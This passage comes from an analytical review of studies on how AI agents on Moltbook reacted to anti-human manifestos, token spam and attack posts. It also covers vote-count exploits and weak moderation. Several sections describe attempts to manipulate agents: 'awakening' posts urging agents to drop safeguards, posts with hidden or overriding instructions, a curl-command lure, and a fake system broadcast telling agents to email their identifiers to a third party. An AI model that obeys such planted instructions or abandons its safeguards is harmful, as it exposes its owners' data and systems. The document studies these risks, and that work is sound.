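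The choice of comments may also have lowered the count of objections. Each top-level pair consists of a post and its first comment, and on Moltbook the first comment usually came from a fast automated responder. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, and a considered objection would more likely have come later.

The high share of unrelated comments is more plausible because other researchers found so much spam. Zerhoudi and colleagues support it with a measure of shared vocabulary, which divides the number of words a comment and its post have in common by the number of different words in both together. They report 3.2% in one place and 0.69% in another. A short comment on a long post always scores low on this measure. For example, a comment with 40 different words that shares ten of them with a post of 100 different words scores under 8%, even if it is on topic.

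Hua and colleagues studied gossip, which they define as talk that judges someone who is absent, and recorded whether each reply agreed with the judgment, challenged it or only added to it. Of the 239 on-topic replies by agents, 67.4% agreed and 10.0% challenged. Challenges made up about 5% of all replies, including off-topic ones, which is roughly 500 times the rate that Zerhoudi and colleagues found for conflict.

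Part of that difference is real, because a post that criticises someone is more likely to draw disagreement than a cryptocurrency advertisement, and only 2.5% of posts in a random sample were gossip. But even if agents challenged posts only in gossip threads, and those threads drew a proportional share of replies, challenges would be about 0.13% of all replies, over ten times the reported 0.01%. The classifier therefore almost certainly missed most of the disagreement it was meant to detect.

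Hua and colleagues agree with Zerhoudi and colleagues on the broader point that agents argue less than people do. Among threads with at least one usable reply, 21.3% of those on Moltbook contained a challenge, compared with 65.1% on PTT. The gap remained after they adjusted for errors that human checkers had found, with PTT's rate estimated at 1.5 to 3.6 times Moltbook's. The evidence for individual replies was weaker, and after the same adjustment the two sites might not have differed. The Moltbook figures also come from only 61 threads.

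Hua and colleagues' results make Zhang and colleagues' 7.5% more credible. The two groups used different methods on different kinds of post, and both found that between about one in twenty and one in ten replies opposed the post. They differed in how much agreement they found. In the gossip threads, agreement outnumbered challenge by nearly seven to one, while among replies to attack posts, defensive replies outnumbered compliant ones. Agents may have been warier of an attack than of a complaint about another agent, which would be encouraging. But Hua and colleagues would have counted many friendly philosophical replies as agreement, and Zhang and colleagues put those in a separate category, so the difference may come more from how the replies were labelled than from how the agents behaved.

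### Does debating a hostile post make an agent vulnerable?

Zhang and colleagues treat the 17.0% as a warning. They call it "thoughtfulness as vulnerability" and argue that the training that makes models good at discussing ideas also makes them easy to attack with ideas. As evidence, they cite the popularity of the "awakening" posts, which urged agents to drop their safeguards and presented this as philosophy.

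Philosophical discussion of an anti-human post is weak evidence of danger, because agents can discuss a view without endorsing it, and a philosophical reply may be an objection. Almost any classifier would label Grok's message to the agents of Moltbook as philosophical engagement, though it was a plea against hostility. Zhang and colleagues also count compliance separately, and it was the least common of the three responses. Evidence that philosophical discussion regularly leads agents to give in would ideally show the same agents complying later, by dropping a safeguard or following a harmful instruction. The published figures don't track agents from one reply to the next.

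Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often agents replied philosophically to harmless posts, so there is no baseline for the 17.0%. Agents on Moltbook often philosophised. When Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 2.5 million posts and comments by topic, 22.5% fell under identity and consciousness and another 21.4% under abstract opinions on subjects such as philosophy and power. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared Moltbook threads with human discussions on Reddit and found that people responded to particular cultural or personal situations, while agents often turned the same broad subjects into talk about AI identity or meaning. Given these findings, 17.0% doesn't look high, and agents may even have philosophised less in reply to anti-human posts than to harmless ones.

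Another of their own findings counts against the claim. Agents that used the most language about identity and consciousness interacted with 38% fewer partners than agents that used somewhat less. The researchers conclude that such language is more a stylistic habit than a way of connecting with others. If so, an agent that answers the manifesto with three sentences on the nature of consciousness may be doing what it does under every post. Its reply would do little to defend humanity, but it would also be little evidence that "evil" had begun to persuade it.

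The worry is more reasonable for posts that ask the reader to change. A debate about whether AIs should replace humans leaves an agent with nothing to act on, but an agent that debates whether to keep its own guidelines might write its conclusion into its memory or persona file. EnronEnjoyer's post asked readers to change, and it had more comments than the manifesto.

A researcher could use the archive for a better test by matching agents that replied philosophically to an "awakening" post with similar agents that warned against it or never commented, then comparing what each group wrote over the following week. If the first group became more hostile to humans or more willing to follow risky instructions, that would support Zhang and colleagues' argument.

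## Did agents object more to unsafe instructions and spam?

Agents on Moltbook objected to unsafe instructions and spam, and there are some signs that they objected to these more readily than to calls for human extinction. The published numbers aren't enough to be sure, because each research group counted objections differently. Zhang and colleagues report a 7.5% rate of defensive replies, but they pool seven kinds of attack without a breakdown, so that figure can't be used for this comparison. The most relevant evidence comes from a study of replies to posts that contained instructions and a study of complaints about a flood of cryptocurrency posts.

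### Cautionary replies to instructions

Instructions from other agents can do damage that a manifesto can't, because many OpenClaw agents can run commands on their owners' computers. An agent that obeys a post might install malicious software or send a password to a stranger. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) asked how common instructions were and whether other agents cautioned against them. They analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from an early snapshot of the archive that Zhang and colleagues also used.

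The researchers gave each post a risk score, the number of instruction cues divided by the number of words. The cues include verbs such as "do", "use", "run" and "execute", expressions of obligation such as "should" and "must", and phrases such as "how to". They called the 7,173 posts (18.4%) that scored above zero "action-inducing".

They then used keywords to sort each comment into one of four classes. Comments with phrases like "good idea" or "this works" counted as endorsement, those with phrases like "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this" as norm enforcement, and insults and open hostility as toxicity. Most comments fit none of these and were classed as "other". Endorsements outnumbered norm enforcement overall, but norm enforcement made up a larger share of the comments under action-inducing posts than under other posts, while endorsement made up a slightly smaller share. Toxic comments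 were rare under both kinds of post.

Manik and Wang call the difference significant, but they report neither its size nor a statistical test in the text. They also had few comments, about one for every seven posts. If those comments were spread evenly across posts, roughly 1,050 were replies to action-inducing posts. If 5% of those were cautionary, the finding would depend on about 50 comments.

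The risk score is a poor measure of risk. The sentence "I must admit that I use my free time badly" scores 0.2 because two of its ten words are cues, but it contains no request or instruction. Longer posts are also more likely to contain at least one cue. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts that drew engagement averaged 147 words, while ignored posts averaged 34, so length affects which posts get replies. It may also affect the kind of replies they get, since a long post gives readers more to question.

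The keywords for comments cause a more serious problem. Suppose an agent posts advice on how to protect passwords, and another replies, "Agreed, storing them in plain text is unsafe." The reply supports the post, but the word "unsafe" could get it counted as norm enforcement. Such exchanges were probably common, because Zhang and colleagues found that 13.6% of posts touched on security or attacks. Security advice contains many instructions, and replies to it often use words like "risky", so these exchanges alone could produce the pattern that Manik and Wang found.

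Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that agents objected more to instructions than to hostility toward humans. Manik and Wang compared action-inducing posts with all other posts, most of which gave agents nothing to object to. Some anti-human posts may also have been grouped with the unsafe commands, because a manifesto that said AIs "must" replace humans would count as action-inducing.

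### Complaints about token spam

The flood of cryptocurrency posts came from a scheme called MBC-20. To claim tokens, an agent publishes a post containing one short line of code, and a program outside Moltbook reads the post and credits the agent's account. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) reports that outside developers adapted the scheme from a similar one for Bitcoin. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of these posts, 96% of everything posted on the site that day. Each post was harmless to its readers, but together they buried other posts.

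Feng and colleagues used the flood to study norm enforcement. They started with 189 submolts that had at least 100 posts and removed 29 whose descriptions mentioned cryptocurrency or tokens. They found minting posts in 47 of the remaining 160 and called those 47 "invaded". Across all 160, they found 886 distinct posts that discussed the minting in ordinary language. They classed 217 of these as strong complaints and 88 as soft ones, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the format of the minting code). Together, the complaints made up 34% of the posts. The other 581 posts mentioned the minting without judging it.

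Agents discussed the minting in 30 of the invaded submolts and complained about it in 21 of those. They also discussed it in 60 submolts it had never reached and complained in 30 of those. Feng and colleagues take the complaints in uninvaded submolts as a sign that agents enforce norms across community boundaries.

A simpler explanation is that an agent that posts only in a philosophy submolt may still read a feed full of minting code from elsewhere. The complaint about "my feed" fits this better than the idea that the agent was defending somebody else's community. Direct exposure also seems to have mattered. Including submolts that never mentioned the minting, agents complained in 45% of the submolts invaded by minting posts and 27% of the others. Some of that gap may be due to size, since a busier submolt is more likely to contain both a minting post and a complaint.

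Moltbook may have prompted some of the complaints. From 14 February, its skill file included a rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the main submolt. The study's data run to 28 February, so agents that complained in the last two weeks may have been repeating a rule they had just read.

The complaints were also a weak form of norm enforcement, because the agents made them in separate posts and so mostly told each other rather than the offenders. Ayan followed the site until late March and found that fewer than 4% of the agents that posted had published both conversation and token transactions (mainly minting posts). Only 8.2% of transaction posts received any comment, compared with 61.3% of conversational posts. Replies would have achieved little anyway, because an account that publishes only lines of code probably doesn't read them.

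Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the same platform and reported "no evidence of agents enforcing community norms". They relied on votes and on a program that looked for disagreement in replies, so they would have missed complaints posted separately. Complaints were also rare, which helps reconcile the two findings. Feng and colleagues found 305 complaints about the spam in a collection with about 447,000 posts that weren't minting, or roughly one in 1,500. At that rate, a typical agent browsing the site would seldom have come across a complaint.

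### Malicious posts and direct requests

*When Agents Talk* (2026), by security researchers at 10a Labs, covers the widest range of harmful posts. The researchers used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February. It marked 12.9% as manipulative, 3.7% as toxic and 1.5% as malicious, which includes scams, stolen passwords and harmful commands. The researchers warn that the manipulative class is probably too broad.

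The study did not classify the replies, so it gives no rate of objection to manipulation. It also did not try to measure whether harmful posts changed agents' behaviour. Among posts with more than 50 comments, the 113 about malicious skills and other untrustworthy code averaged 1,540 comments, the 20 about human extinction and AI control averaged 773, and the 60 in a cluster of AI spam averaged 733.

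Agents therefore seem to have started more popular threads about unsafe software than about extinction, and to have commented more on them. That fits the idea that concrete dangers concern them more. But comment counts include spam and agreement as well as objections, and a few very long threads can greatly raise an average. The counts are also doubtful, because the researchers report "over 140,000" comments on all 4,943 posts, while multiplying out the averages gives about 229,000 for the largest topic alone.

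Posts that tried to do harm directly usually attracted much less discussion. The 50 that distributed software for taking over a computer averaged about four comments each, so they could have received only a few objections. Posts with hidden or overriding instructions averaged 112 comments, but there were only 23 of them.

10a Labs also documented anti-human spam. On 31 January, two accounts named Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 5,295 posts that asked for upvotes and ended with "No more humans". Almost 5,000 of them appeared within one minute. The researchers think one person probably controlled both accounts with a script.

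This flood could distort the other studies. Its text includes "do good not bad", and "do" is one of Manik and Wang's instruction cues, so the flood could account for most of their 7,173 action-inducing posts if their snapshot captured all of it. Zhang and colleagues counted only 646 anti-human posts over a period that included 31 January, so either their archive lacked most of the flood or their keywords missed it. Adding it would raise the anti-human share from 0.47% to more than 4%, but the increase would come from two accounts repeating a slogan, which is little evidence of what agents in general think.

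In two tests, people made unsafe requests to agents. In *Undercover on Moltbook*, a researcher at the security company Tenable describes posting requests for information about agents' computers and trying to get agents to run a command. The researcher had "minimal success", though some agents gave away details such as their owners' names. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester asked an agent belonging to someone else to publish a fake system broadcast on Moltbook. The broadcast contained hidden instructions for other agents to email their identifiers to a third party and spread a false story about a data wipe. The tester claimed to have special permission and also tried putting instructions in an image. The agent did not comply in any of more than 14 variations.

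That is a good result, but it concerns one agent, and declining a direct request is different from objecting to a post unprompted. Ignoring a malicious command matters more than objecting to it, so a low rate of objection to such commands is less worrying than a high rate of compliance would be.

### Do concrete harms explain the difference?

It would make sense for agents to object more readily to a concrete harm than to the manifesto's abstract call for extinction, which contains nothing an agent could act on right away. An agent can answer an unsafe command by naming the danger and suggesting a safer way to do the job, which is the kind of help developers train assistants to give. Models have also learned from many forum threads in which programmers warn each other not to run a piece of code. Spam affects what an agent itself reads, so the agent has something specific to complain about.

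The studies can't confirm this, because they measured different things.

| What agents could object to | What researchers counted as an objection | What they compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of attack post, pooled | A reply that warns or reports | All replies to those posts | 7.5% |
| Posts with instruction cues | A reply with a cautionary keyword | Replies to posts without cues | More frequent, by an unstated amount |
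| Token-minting posts | A separate post that complains | All posts that discuss the minting in ordinary language | 34% |

The 34% and the 7.5% are not comparable, so they don't show that agents minded spam more than four times as much as attacks. The 34% comes from posts about minting, and agents that write a whole post about it often do so because it annoys them. The 7.5% includes replies from automated accounts that comment on everything. Getting a comparable figure for the manifesto would require collecting posts about it elsewhere on the site and counting how many condemned it.

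Counting complaints per offending post reverses the ranking. Feng and colleagues' collection contains nearly 600,000 minting posts and 305 complaints, or about one complaint for every 2,000 posts. The manifesto was a single post, and it drew about 222 defensive replies if the pooled rate applied to it. This comparison isn't fair either, since one complaint can cover all the minting posts, but it shows that the raw percentages mean little.

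The keyword methods are also biased towards the explanation under test, because a search for warnings will find more objections to things people normally warn about, even if agents oppose everything equally. Words like "unsafe" and "risky" fit a reply to a dangerous command much better than a reply to a call for genocide. Zhang and colleagues' defensive category and Manik and Wang's norm enforcement category would probably both have missed profwhiskers' defence of humans and the published refusal to engage.

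Owners' instructions could produce the same pattern even if the model made no judgment about which harms matter. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* includes a sample of cautious rules, under which an agent must not follow instructions in other agents' posts and must avoid "taking controversial positions". An agent with those rules would resist an unsafe command and keep quiet about human extinction, even if the underlying model would strongly condemn it when asked by a user.

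It is therefore plausible, but only weakly supported, that agents object more to concrete harms. The best evidence is the complaints about minting, which agents made unprompted in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. The "awakening" posts would be a harder test of this idea, because they use philosophical language to make a practical request, that agents drop their safeguards. Agents should have warned against these posts more than against the manifesto if they respond mainly to what a post would have them do, and treated them as one more discussion of freedom if they respond mainly to how it sounds.

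## Did votes or moderators push the posts down?

Agents could downvote a hostile post instead of replying to it, which would help push it down the feed, but they almost never did. There is no documented case of a moderator removing an anti-human post, although some moderators probably had the power to.

### The manifesto's disputed score

Published figures for the manifesto's popularity range from 190 to more than 110,000. A LessWrong commenter, under *36,000 AI Agents Are Now Speedrunning Civilization*, described it as the third most upvoted post on the agents' site, with 44,000 upvotes. Press reports gave 65,000 and later 111,380. We Got This Covered appears to have taken the latter figure from The Sun. But the post has a score of 190 in the archive that Zhang and colleagues studied, which ends on 5 February.

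There were far too few downvotes to bring the manifesto's score down from 111,380 to 190. On a site like Reddit, a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so that drop would have taken more than 111,000 downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 on all 1.3 million posts in their collection, which runs to 9 March. Jiang and colleagues listed the ten most downvoted posts from before 1 February, and the manifesto isn't among them. The tenth had 44 downvotes, so the manifesto had at most 44, unless their collection missed it.

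The archive is also unlikely to have recorded the manifesto before the votes arrived. When The Express Tribune looked at the post, it had tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion. The archive lists 2,966 comments alongside the score of 190, which suggests that it recorded the post after the newspaper looked. The most likely explanation is that Moltbook cancelled votes it considered fake.

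Other numbers support this. Jiang and colleagues found 316,857 upvotes on "A Message from Shellraiser", in which an agent declared itself the forum's ruler, and Zhang and colleagues found a score of 730,718 on "NUCLEAR WAR". Yet the highest total in Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger and later collection is 7,858. The agent with the most karma, roughly a running total of the votes an agent has received, had 235,000 and only four posts, which couldn't have produced that much with at most 7,858 upvotes each. Zerhoudi and colleagues think somebody allocated karma to such accounts from outside. A simpler explanation seems to be that Moltbook corrected the totals on posts but not the agents' karma.

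If there was a correction, it was uneven. The archive that gives the manifesto 190 still gives EnronEnjoyer's "Awakening Code" 719,000.

### How the totals got so high

CircuitDreamer's report on the voting flaw, "The Scoreboard is Fake", described a race condition. When an agent votes, the server should check whether that agent has already voted on the post before recording the vote. If 50 requests arrive together, the server can check them all before recording any, and it then counts all 50. If every request got through, somebody with about 2,200 accounts could have produced the manifesto's 111,380 upvotes.

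Accounts were easy to get. The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents, or about 94 agents per owner, according to Fortune (2026). Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, also obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the site. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* puts the number of exposed access tokens at 1.5 million. Anyone who found the same security flaw before Moltbook fixed it could have voted as a large number of agents without using the race condition.

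Astral Codex Ten reported that Shellraiser's post had more upvotes than there were agents on the site, while ordinary posts seemed to have one or two each. It concluded that the agent's owner had found an exploit, and that the motive was a Shellraiser cryptocurrency with a nominal market value of $4.35 million. Most of the other top posts on Jiang and colleagues' list promoted tokens or disputed Shellraiser's crown. The manifesto didn't advertise anything, so whoever upvoted it may have done so for amusement or to test the exploit.

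The scores of the "awakening" posts also look mechanical. "NUCLEAR WAR" and SlimeZone's "Awakening to Autonomy" finished ten points apart, at 730,718 and 730,708, and EnronEnjoyer's post had exactly 719,000. Thousands of agents voting independently probably wouldn't produce such figures. Zhang and colleagues concluded from such scores that Moltbook's ranking rewarded attacks, because attack posts averaged 309 points and normal posts averaged 51. But the attack average includes several scores above 500,000, so it is a very poor measure of what agents approved of. The ranking may still have amplified the posts, because a fake vote raises a post in the feed as much as a real one.

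Even a genuine upvote is weak evidence of agreement. One agent got many votes for a post whose title said it would reach the top of the main submolt and ended, "Sorry to trick all the agents in upvoting." Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between upvotes and either a post's length (0.063) or the presence of a link (0.018). This doesn't prove that votes ignored quality, as they claim, because a long post isn't necessarily a good one. Upvotes correlated more strongly with the number of comments (0.317). That fits their explanation that agents vote on what they happen to see, so early votes bring a post more views and then more votes.

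### How rare downvotes were

Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes on Moltbook posts, so downvotes made up 0.6% of the votes. They estimate that downvotes are typically 10 to 20% of votes on Reddit. More than 99% of Moltbook posts had no downvotes. The 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes, or about one for every 6,200 comments.

The same researchers counted a post or comment as harmful if a program had labelled it toxic, manipulative or malicious. The ten authors with the most such items wrote 141,258 of them, a fifth of all the harmful items in the labelled data.

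| Votes on | Upvotes | Downvotes | Upvotes per downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 3,156,630 | 19,340 | 163 |
| All comments | 851,483 | 1,084 | 786 |
| The ten authors with the most harmful items | 80,291 | 218 | 368 |
| One of the ten, whose output was 99.1% harmful | 5,933 | 165 | 36 |
| The other nine | 74,358 | 53 | 1,403 |

Posts and comments overall received 196 upvotes per downvote, so the ten authors attracted downvotes at about half the usual rate. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't reliably penalise unsafe behaviour, which seems right.

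However, one author received 165 of the 218 downvotes. Nearly everything it wrote was harmful, and downvotes made up 2.7% of the votes it received, about five times the site's average. Agents, or the people behind them, may have noticed how harmful the account was. But another of the ten authors, whose output was 93.9% harmful, received no downvotes.

The study keeps the posters anonymous, and its labels cover scams and insults as well as contempt for humans, so we can't tell from these figures how agents voted on anti-human posts specifically. For the manifesto, the best evidence is that it isn't on Jiang and colleagues' list of the most downvoted posts. If the pooled rate of defensive replies applied to its thread, about 200 comments warned against it or reported it. On a human forum, it would be strange to see that many such comments and fewer than 50 downvotes, since downvoting takes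 less effort than commenting.

The manifesto probably slid down the front page anyway. Each post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' collection has a "hot score" as well as a plain score, and on sites modelled on Reddit the hot score usually falls as a post ages. With tens of thousands of new posts arriving every day in early February, an old post would soon have dropped off the front page whether or not anyone disliked it.

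### The posts that agents did downvote

Seven of the ten most downvoted posts on Jiang and colleagues' list were also among the ten most upvoted. Everyone could see these seven posts, so they drew both upvotes and downvotes, which makes the other three more informative.

The post that admitted to tricking agents into upvoting it got 121 downvotes. Another, which bet that fewer than 10% of agents could run a certain "curl" command, got 100. Curl is a standard tool for exchanging data with a web address, so an agent that took the bet might have sent information to a stranger. A third post, "ama ig" ("ask me anything, I guess"), by someone claiming to be a human who had hacked into the site, got 44. Jiang and colleagues report that the last two drew largely consistent disapproval, and infer that agents as a community were averse to malicious instructions and human infiltrators.

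The curl post supports the idea that agents react more strongly to a concrete danger than to a call for extinction, but the inference about the whole community rests on only two posts and 144 votes. By the end of January, 12,684 agents had published a post or founded a submolt. Even if each of the curl post's 100 downvotes came from a different one of these agents, fewer than 1% of them voted against it. If CircuitDreamer's method also worked for downvotes, two accounts could have cast all 100.

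The votes against "ama ig" don't show loyalty to humans either, since the agents may have been defending their forum from a human intruder. They seem to have been quicker to downvote a human for showing up than to downvote "evil" for wanting humans dead.

Votes on two posts promoting the $SHIPYARD token allow a rough comparison between anti-human rhetoric and ordinary advertising. "We Did Not Come Here to Obey", which Jiang and colleagues use as a prominent example of anti-human rhetoric, had 104,895 upvotes and 370 downvotes. A plainer advertisement saying the token was on sale had 101,160 upvotes and 713 downvotes. If the downvotes were genuine, agents objected to the plainer advertisement about twice as often as to the call to disobey.

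### Who could remove a post

Each submolt, or community, on Moltbook could have its own moderators. *Module submolt* on docs.rs, which documents a command-line program for using Moltbook, lists commands for appointing and dismissing moderators, pinning posts and changing a community's settings, but none for deleting posts. This is weak evidence that community moderators couldn't delete posts, because the program may not cover everything the site allows. They could have pinned a rebuttal above the manifesto, though nobody has described a case of this.

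The company ran the database, so it could presumably delete any post. Zerhoudi and colleagues' records have one field that marks a post as deleted and another that marks it as spam, so the site clearly had a way to do both. They don't report how many posts were deleted or whether the posters had deleted them. The spam flag was on 131,657 posts, 10% of the total. Token-minting posts, which should be easy for software to catch because they follow a fixed format, made up 64.1% of the main submolt, or some 533,000 posts. Even if every flagged post had been one of these, Moltbook would have flagged fewer than a quarter of them.

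The third possible moderator was Clawd Clawderberg, an agent that Schlicht ran on OpenClaw. Platformer reports that Schlicht and the agent built the first version of the site. According to Built In's *Meet Moltbook, the Social Media Site Where AI Agents Run Wild*, the agent also helps run and moderate it. Neither article says which posts the agent removed or what rules it followed.

This gap is frustrating because Clawderberg may have been the only agent that could have taken the manifesto down. A language model would easily have recognised the post as a call for genocide. If Clawderberg could have deleted it and chose not to, that choice would be stronger evidence of how agents responded than many comments. But it may never have read the post, or Schlicht may have told it to deal only with spam and technical faults.

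Zhang, Jiang, Zerhoudi and their colleagues don't mention any anti-human post being removed, and neither do the news reports that quote the manifesto. nextpit treated the manifesto's presence as the best evidence that Moltbook had no meaningful moderation. Zhang and colleagues write that EnronEnjoyer's post "bypassed standard content moderation" because it looked like philosophy, but they don't describe any such moderation. Elsewhere they say that the agents interacted without human moderators.

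Researchers' archives may be missing posts that moderators deleted quickly. The manifesto stayed up long enough to collect thousands of comments. Nagli found that he could edit any existing post, so outsiders could have tampered with the manifesto before Moltbook fixed the problem with his help.

The agents didn't make up for the lack of moderators. Astral Codex Ten found them oddly relaxed about accounts that spammed hundreds of threads. A few noticed the spam and made vague proposals, but these produced no results. The blog suggested that the models of the time, which could manage tasks of about four hours, were better at starting a moderation effort than at keeping one going.

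### The "No more humans" flood

A moderator might decide to leave the manifesto up as an offensive opinion, but the flood of slogans on 31 January should have been an easy case. Jiang and colleagues found 4,535 nearly identical posts from one account, Hackerclaw, with slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans". Moltbook's skill file allowed one post every 30 minutes, but Hackerclaw's posts came less than ten seconds apart on average. Most of the flood that 10a Labs recorded appeared within a single minute.

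So that day the limit was either written in a file but not enforced, or enforced by a check that a script could get around. A server that counted simultaneous votes before recording any of them might have handled simultaneous posts the same way, though nobody has shown that it did. Moltbook was also slow to remove the posts. Jiang and colleagues could still download them when they built their collection, and they released their first results on 2 February. Moltbook could have removed the posts without judging any opinions, because one account had broken a written rule thousands of times with almost the same text.

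*No Agent's Land*, a study of hostile activity on Moltbook, also describes coordinated campaigns that could publish thousands of posts in minutes, so Hackerclaw's case wasn't entirely unusual.

Jiang and colleagues probably drew the wrong conclusion about how agents behave in crowds because of the flood. They found that the busiest hours had the largest share of harmful posts. The peak came in the hour from 16:00 UTC on 31 January, when 4,995 posts (66.71% of the total) were harmful. They compared this to people losing their individual judgment in a crowd, and suggested that "We Did Not Come Here to Obey", published 47 minutes before that hour began, may have contributed.

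But that hour had about 7,500 posts, and it appears to be the only hour of the day busy enough to contain Hackerclaw's flood of 4,535. If all of those posts fell within it and the labelling program marked them all as harmful, about 16% of the hour's other posts were marked harmful too. That is still higher than the average of just under 10% in other busy hours, but most of the apparent outbreak of hostility came from one script.

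### Rules, advice and the missing downvotes

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared agents' behaviour before and after six changes to Moltbook's instruction files. They conclude that agents changed their behaviour at once when the site enforced limits, but ignored advice until the site made it a step in the heartbeat checklist.

Their best example of an enforced limit's effect is the drop in newcomers' activity after the caps of 8 February. Their main example of advice is voting. The skill file had long included encouragement to upvote good posts, yet 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments never received an upvote. Around 1 March, the site rewrote the checklist and told agents to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". The share of comments with at least one upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

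That is a small effect on which to base such a general conclusion. The share of posts with an upvote fell slightly, from 62.5% to 60.9%, and the researchers had only four days of data after the rewrite. Comment voting had also been growing before the rewrite, since 4.4% of comments had an upvote in the days just before it, compared with 2.7% over the whole 40 days. The number of new posts also halved, which left agents with less to read and perhaps more chance to vote on it.

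The enforced limits didn't always work, either. A cap of 100 comments a day, with 20 seconds between them, had no visible effect when it began on 31 January. One agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second. Even after the February caps, newcomers averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, so the site can't have held all of them to three.

Some of the changes that Zerhoudi and colleagues treat as constraints were only written instructions, not rules enforced by software. The ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main submolt was a line in the skill file, and daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% in the following week. But the minting craze had peaked the week before, so the number would probably have fallen anyway, and after 25 February these posts again made up more than half of the posts there. The new March checklist included an instruction not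 to post "just because it's been a while", and posting fell by 48%. These cases suggest that where an instruction appears matters at least as much as whether software enforces it, because an agent works through the checklist on every visit but may read the skill file only once.

None of these changes targeted hostile content. The maths puzzle that Moltbook introduced on 25 February held back many posts, and the share waiting for verification rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. But the puzzle tested only whether the author could do sums, so an agent like "evil" could solve it and publish, while a friendly agent's post would stay hidden if the agent failed.

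When the manifesto appeared, the checklist covered commenting but not voting, so an agent could object in a comment without downvoting the post. The lack of a downvote is therefore weak evidence that an agent approved of the post.

The checklist explains why most items had no votes, but not why the votes were so one-sided. Upvoting wasn't a step before March either, which should have kept upvotes low too, but posts still collected more than three million, some of them probably fake. Models' general agreeableness is one likely reason for the imbalance.

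The wording of the instructions is another possible explanation. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the files instructed agents to upvote helpful posts and correct wrong ones. An agent that took this literally would have upvoted posts it found helpful and replied to the manifesto with a comment rather than a downvote.

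## Did objections change what happened next in a thread?

Votes and moderators did little to restrain hostile posts on Moltbook. Authors rarely returned to their threads, so objections had few chances to persuade them. Objections may have persuaded agents that read the threads later, but nobody has properly measured that effect.

### Threads without conversation

Agents on Moltbook commented often but rarely answered each other. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first three and a half days, ending on the morning of 31 January, around the time the manifesto was spreading. The average post drew 7.7 direct replies, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. The pattern lasted. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of 519,297 threads with at least one comment, no comment ever got a reply.

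Busy threads were no more conversational than others. Ayan found that 3,504 posts, or 0.16% of the total, received 52.8% of all comments. Most of those comments were short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots, so the manifesto's 2,966 comments are not evidence that agents debated it.

Agents responded quickly when they responded at all. The median first comment on a post arrived after 24 seconds in Holtz's data and 55 seconds in the longer period that Zerhoudi and colleagues covered. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, measured replies to comments during the first week and found that only 9.6% of 223,316 comments got one, compared with 36.2% on six technical subreddits at about the same time. The rate was only 1.8% in philosophy communities, where one might expect more argument. Half of the Moltbook replies arrived within five seconds and 98% within five minutes. An agent that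 wakes every four hours could reply that quickly only by luck, so most of these replies probably came from programs that watched the site continuously.

Post authors rarely took part in their own threads either. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads, while on Reddit authors take part in roughly 30–40% of theirs. The 91.4% is a share of threads rather than of authors, so an agent with 500 commented posts counts 500 times. It may also be slightly too high, because the crawler missed some nested comments, where authors' replies to commenters would appear. Authors took part in 13.1% of threads shortly before the March checklist told agents to answer replies, and in 12.7% over the next four days.

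Comments also seemed to share few words with the posts above them. Zerhoudi and colleagues report this overlap as 0.69% in one place and 3.2% in another, without explaining the difference, though both figures are supposed to be the same measure applied to direct replies. For a comment with 40 different words and a post with 100, 0.69% means about one shared word and 3.2% means about four. Two English texts of that length would usually share more than one word through "the", "to" and "is" alone, so the higher figure is more believable for ordinary text. The lower one may come from a count that left out common words.

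Even the higher figure is oddly low. After removing duplicates, Holtz found an average overlap of 4.1% between randomly paired messages. Comments are unlikely to have less in common with their own posts than random messages have with each other, so the researchers probably prepared their texts differently, or spam and very short comments lowered the overlap.

### What happened after a challenge

The most direct study of whether agents respond to criticism is *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (2026). Zhang, Chu and colleagues, a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who counted responses to attack posts, collected Moltbook comments from 28 January to 17 February. They paired five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit, such as the philosophy submolt with r/philosophy and the "builds" submolt with r/buildapc. The Reddit comments date from 2018 to 2021, before chatbots could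 have written many of them.

In this study, a challenge is a reply that disputes an earlier comment's correctness, evidence, meaning or appropriateness. A program searched for phrases such as "source?", "that's wrong" and "disagree", and found 1,005 challenges on Moltbook and 724,664 on Reddit.

The researchers then looked for three outcomes after each challenge. A follow-up was a reply to the challenge from anyone. A return meant that the challenged author posted anywhere in the discussion below the challenge. A repair was an attempt to settle the problem, for instance by clarifying the claim, admitting a mistake or supplying evidence. The program identified repairs by phrases such as "to clarify" and "fair point", and the main measure included only repairs that the challenged author posted directly under the challenge.

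| Average across the five communities | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that answer another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that drew a follow-up | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges that led to an exchange of several turns | 38.5% | 0.09% |
| Challenges followed by a direct repair | 2.6% | 0.0% |

Publicly correcting a false claim in a comment takes three steps. Another agent has to reply to the comment rather than to the original post, the agent that made the claim has to come back and find the challenge, and it then has to respond to the criticism. On Moltbook, few agents replied to comments, and the process nearly always stopped before the first agent came back.

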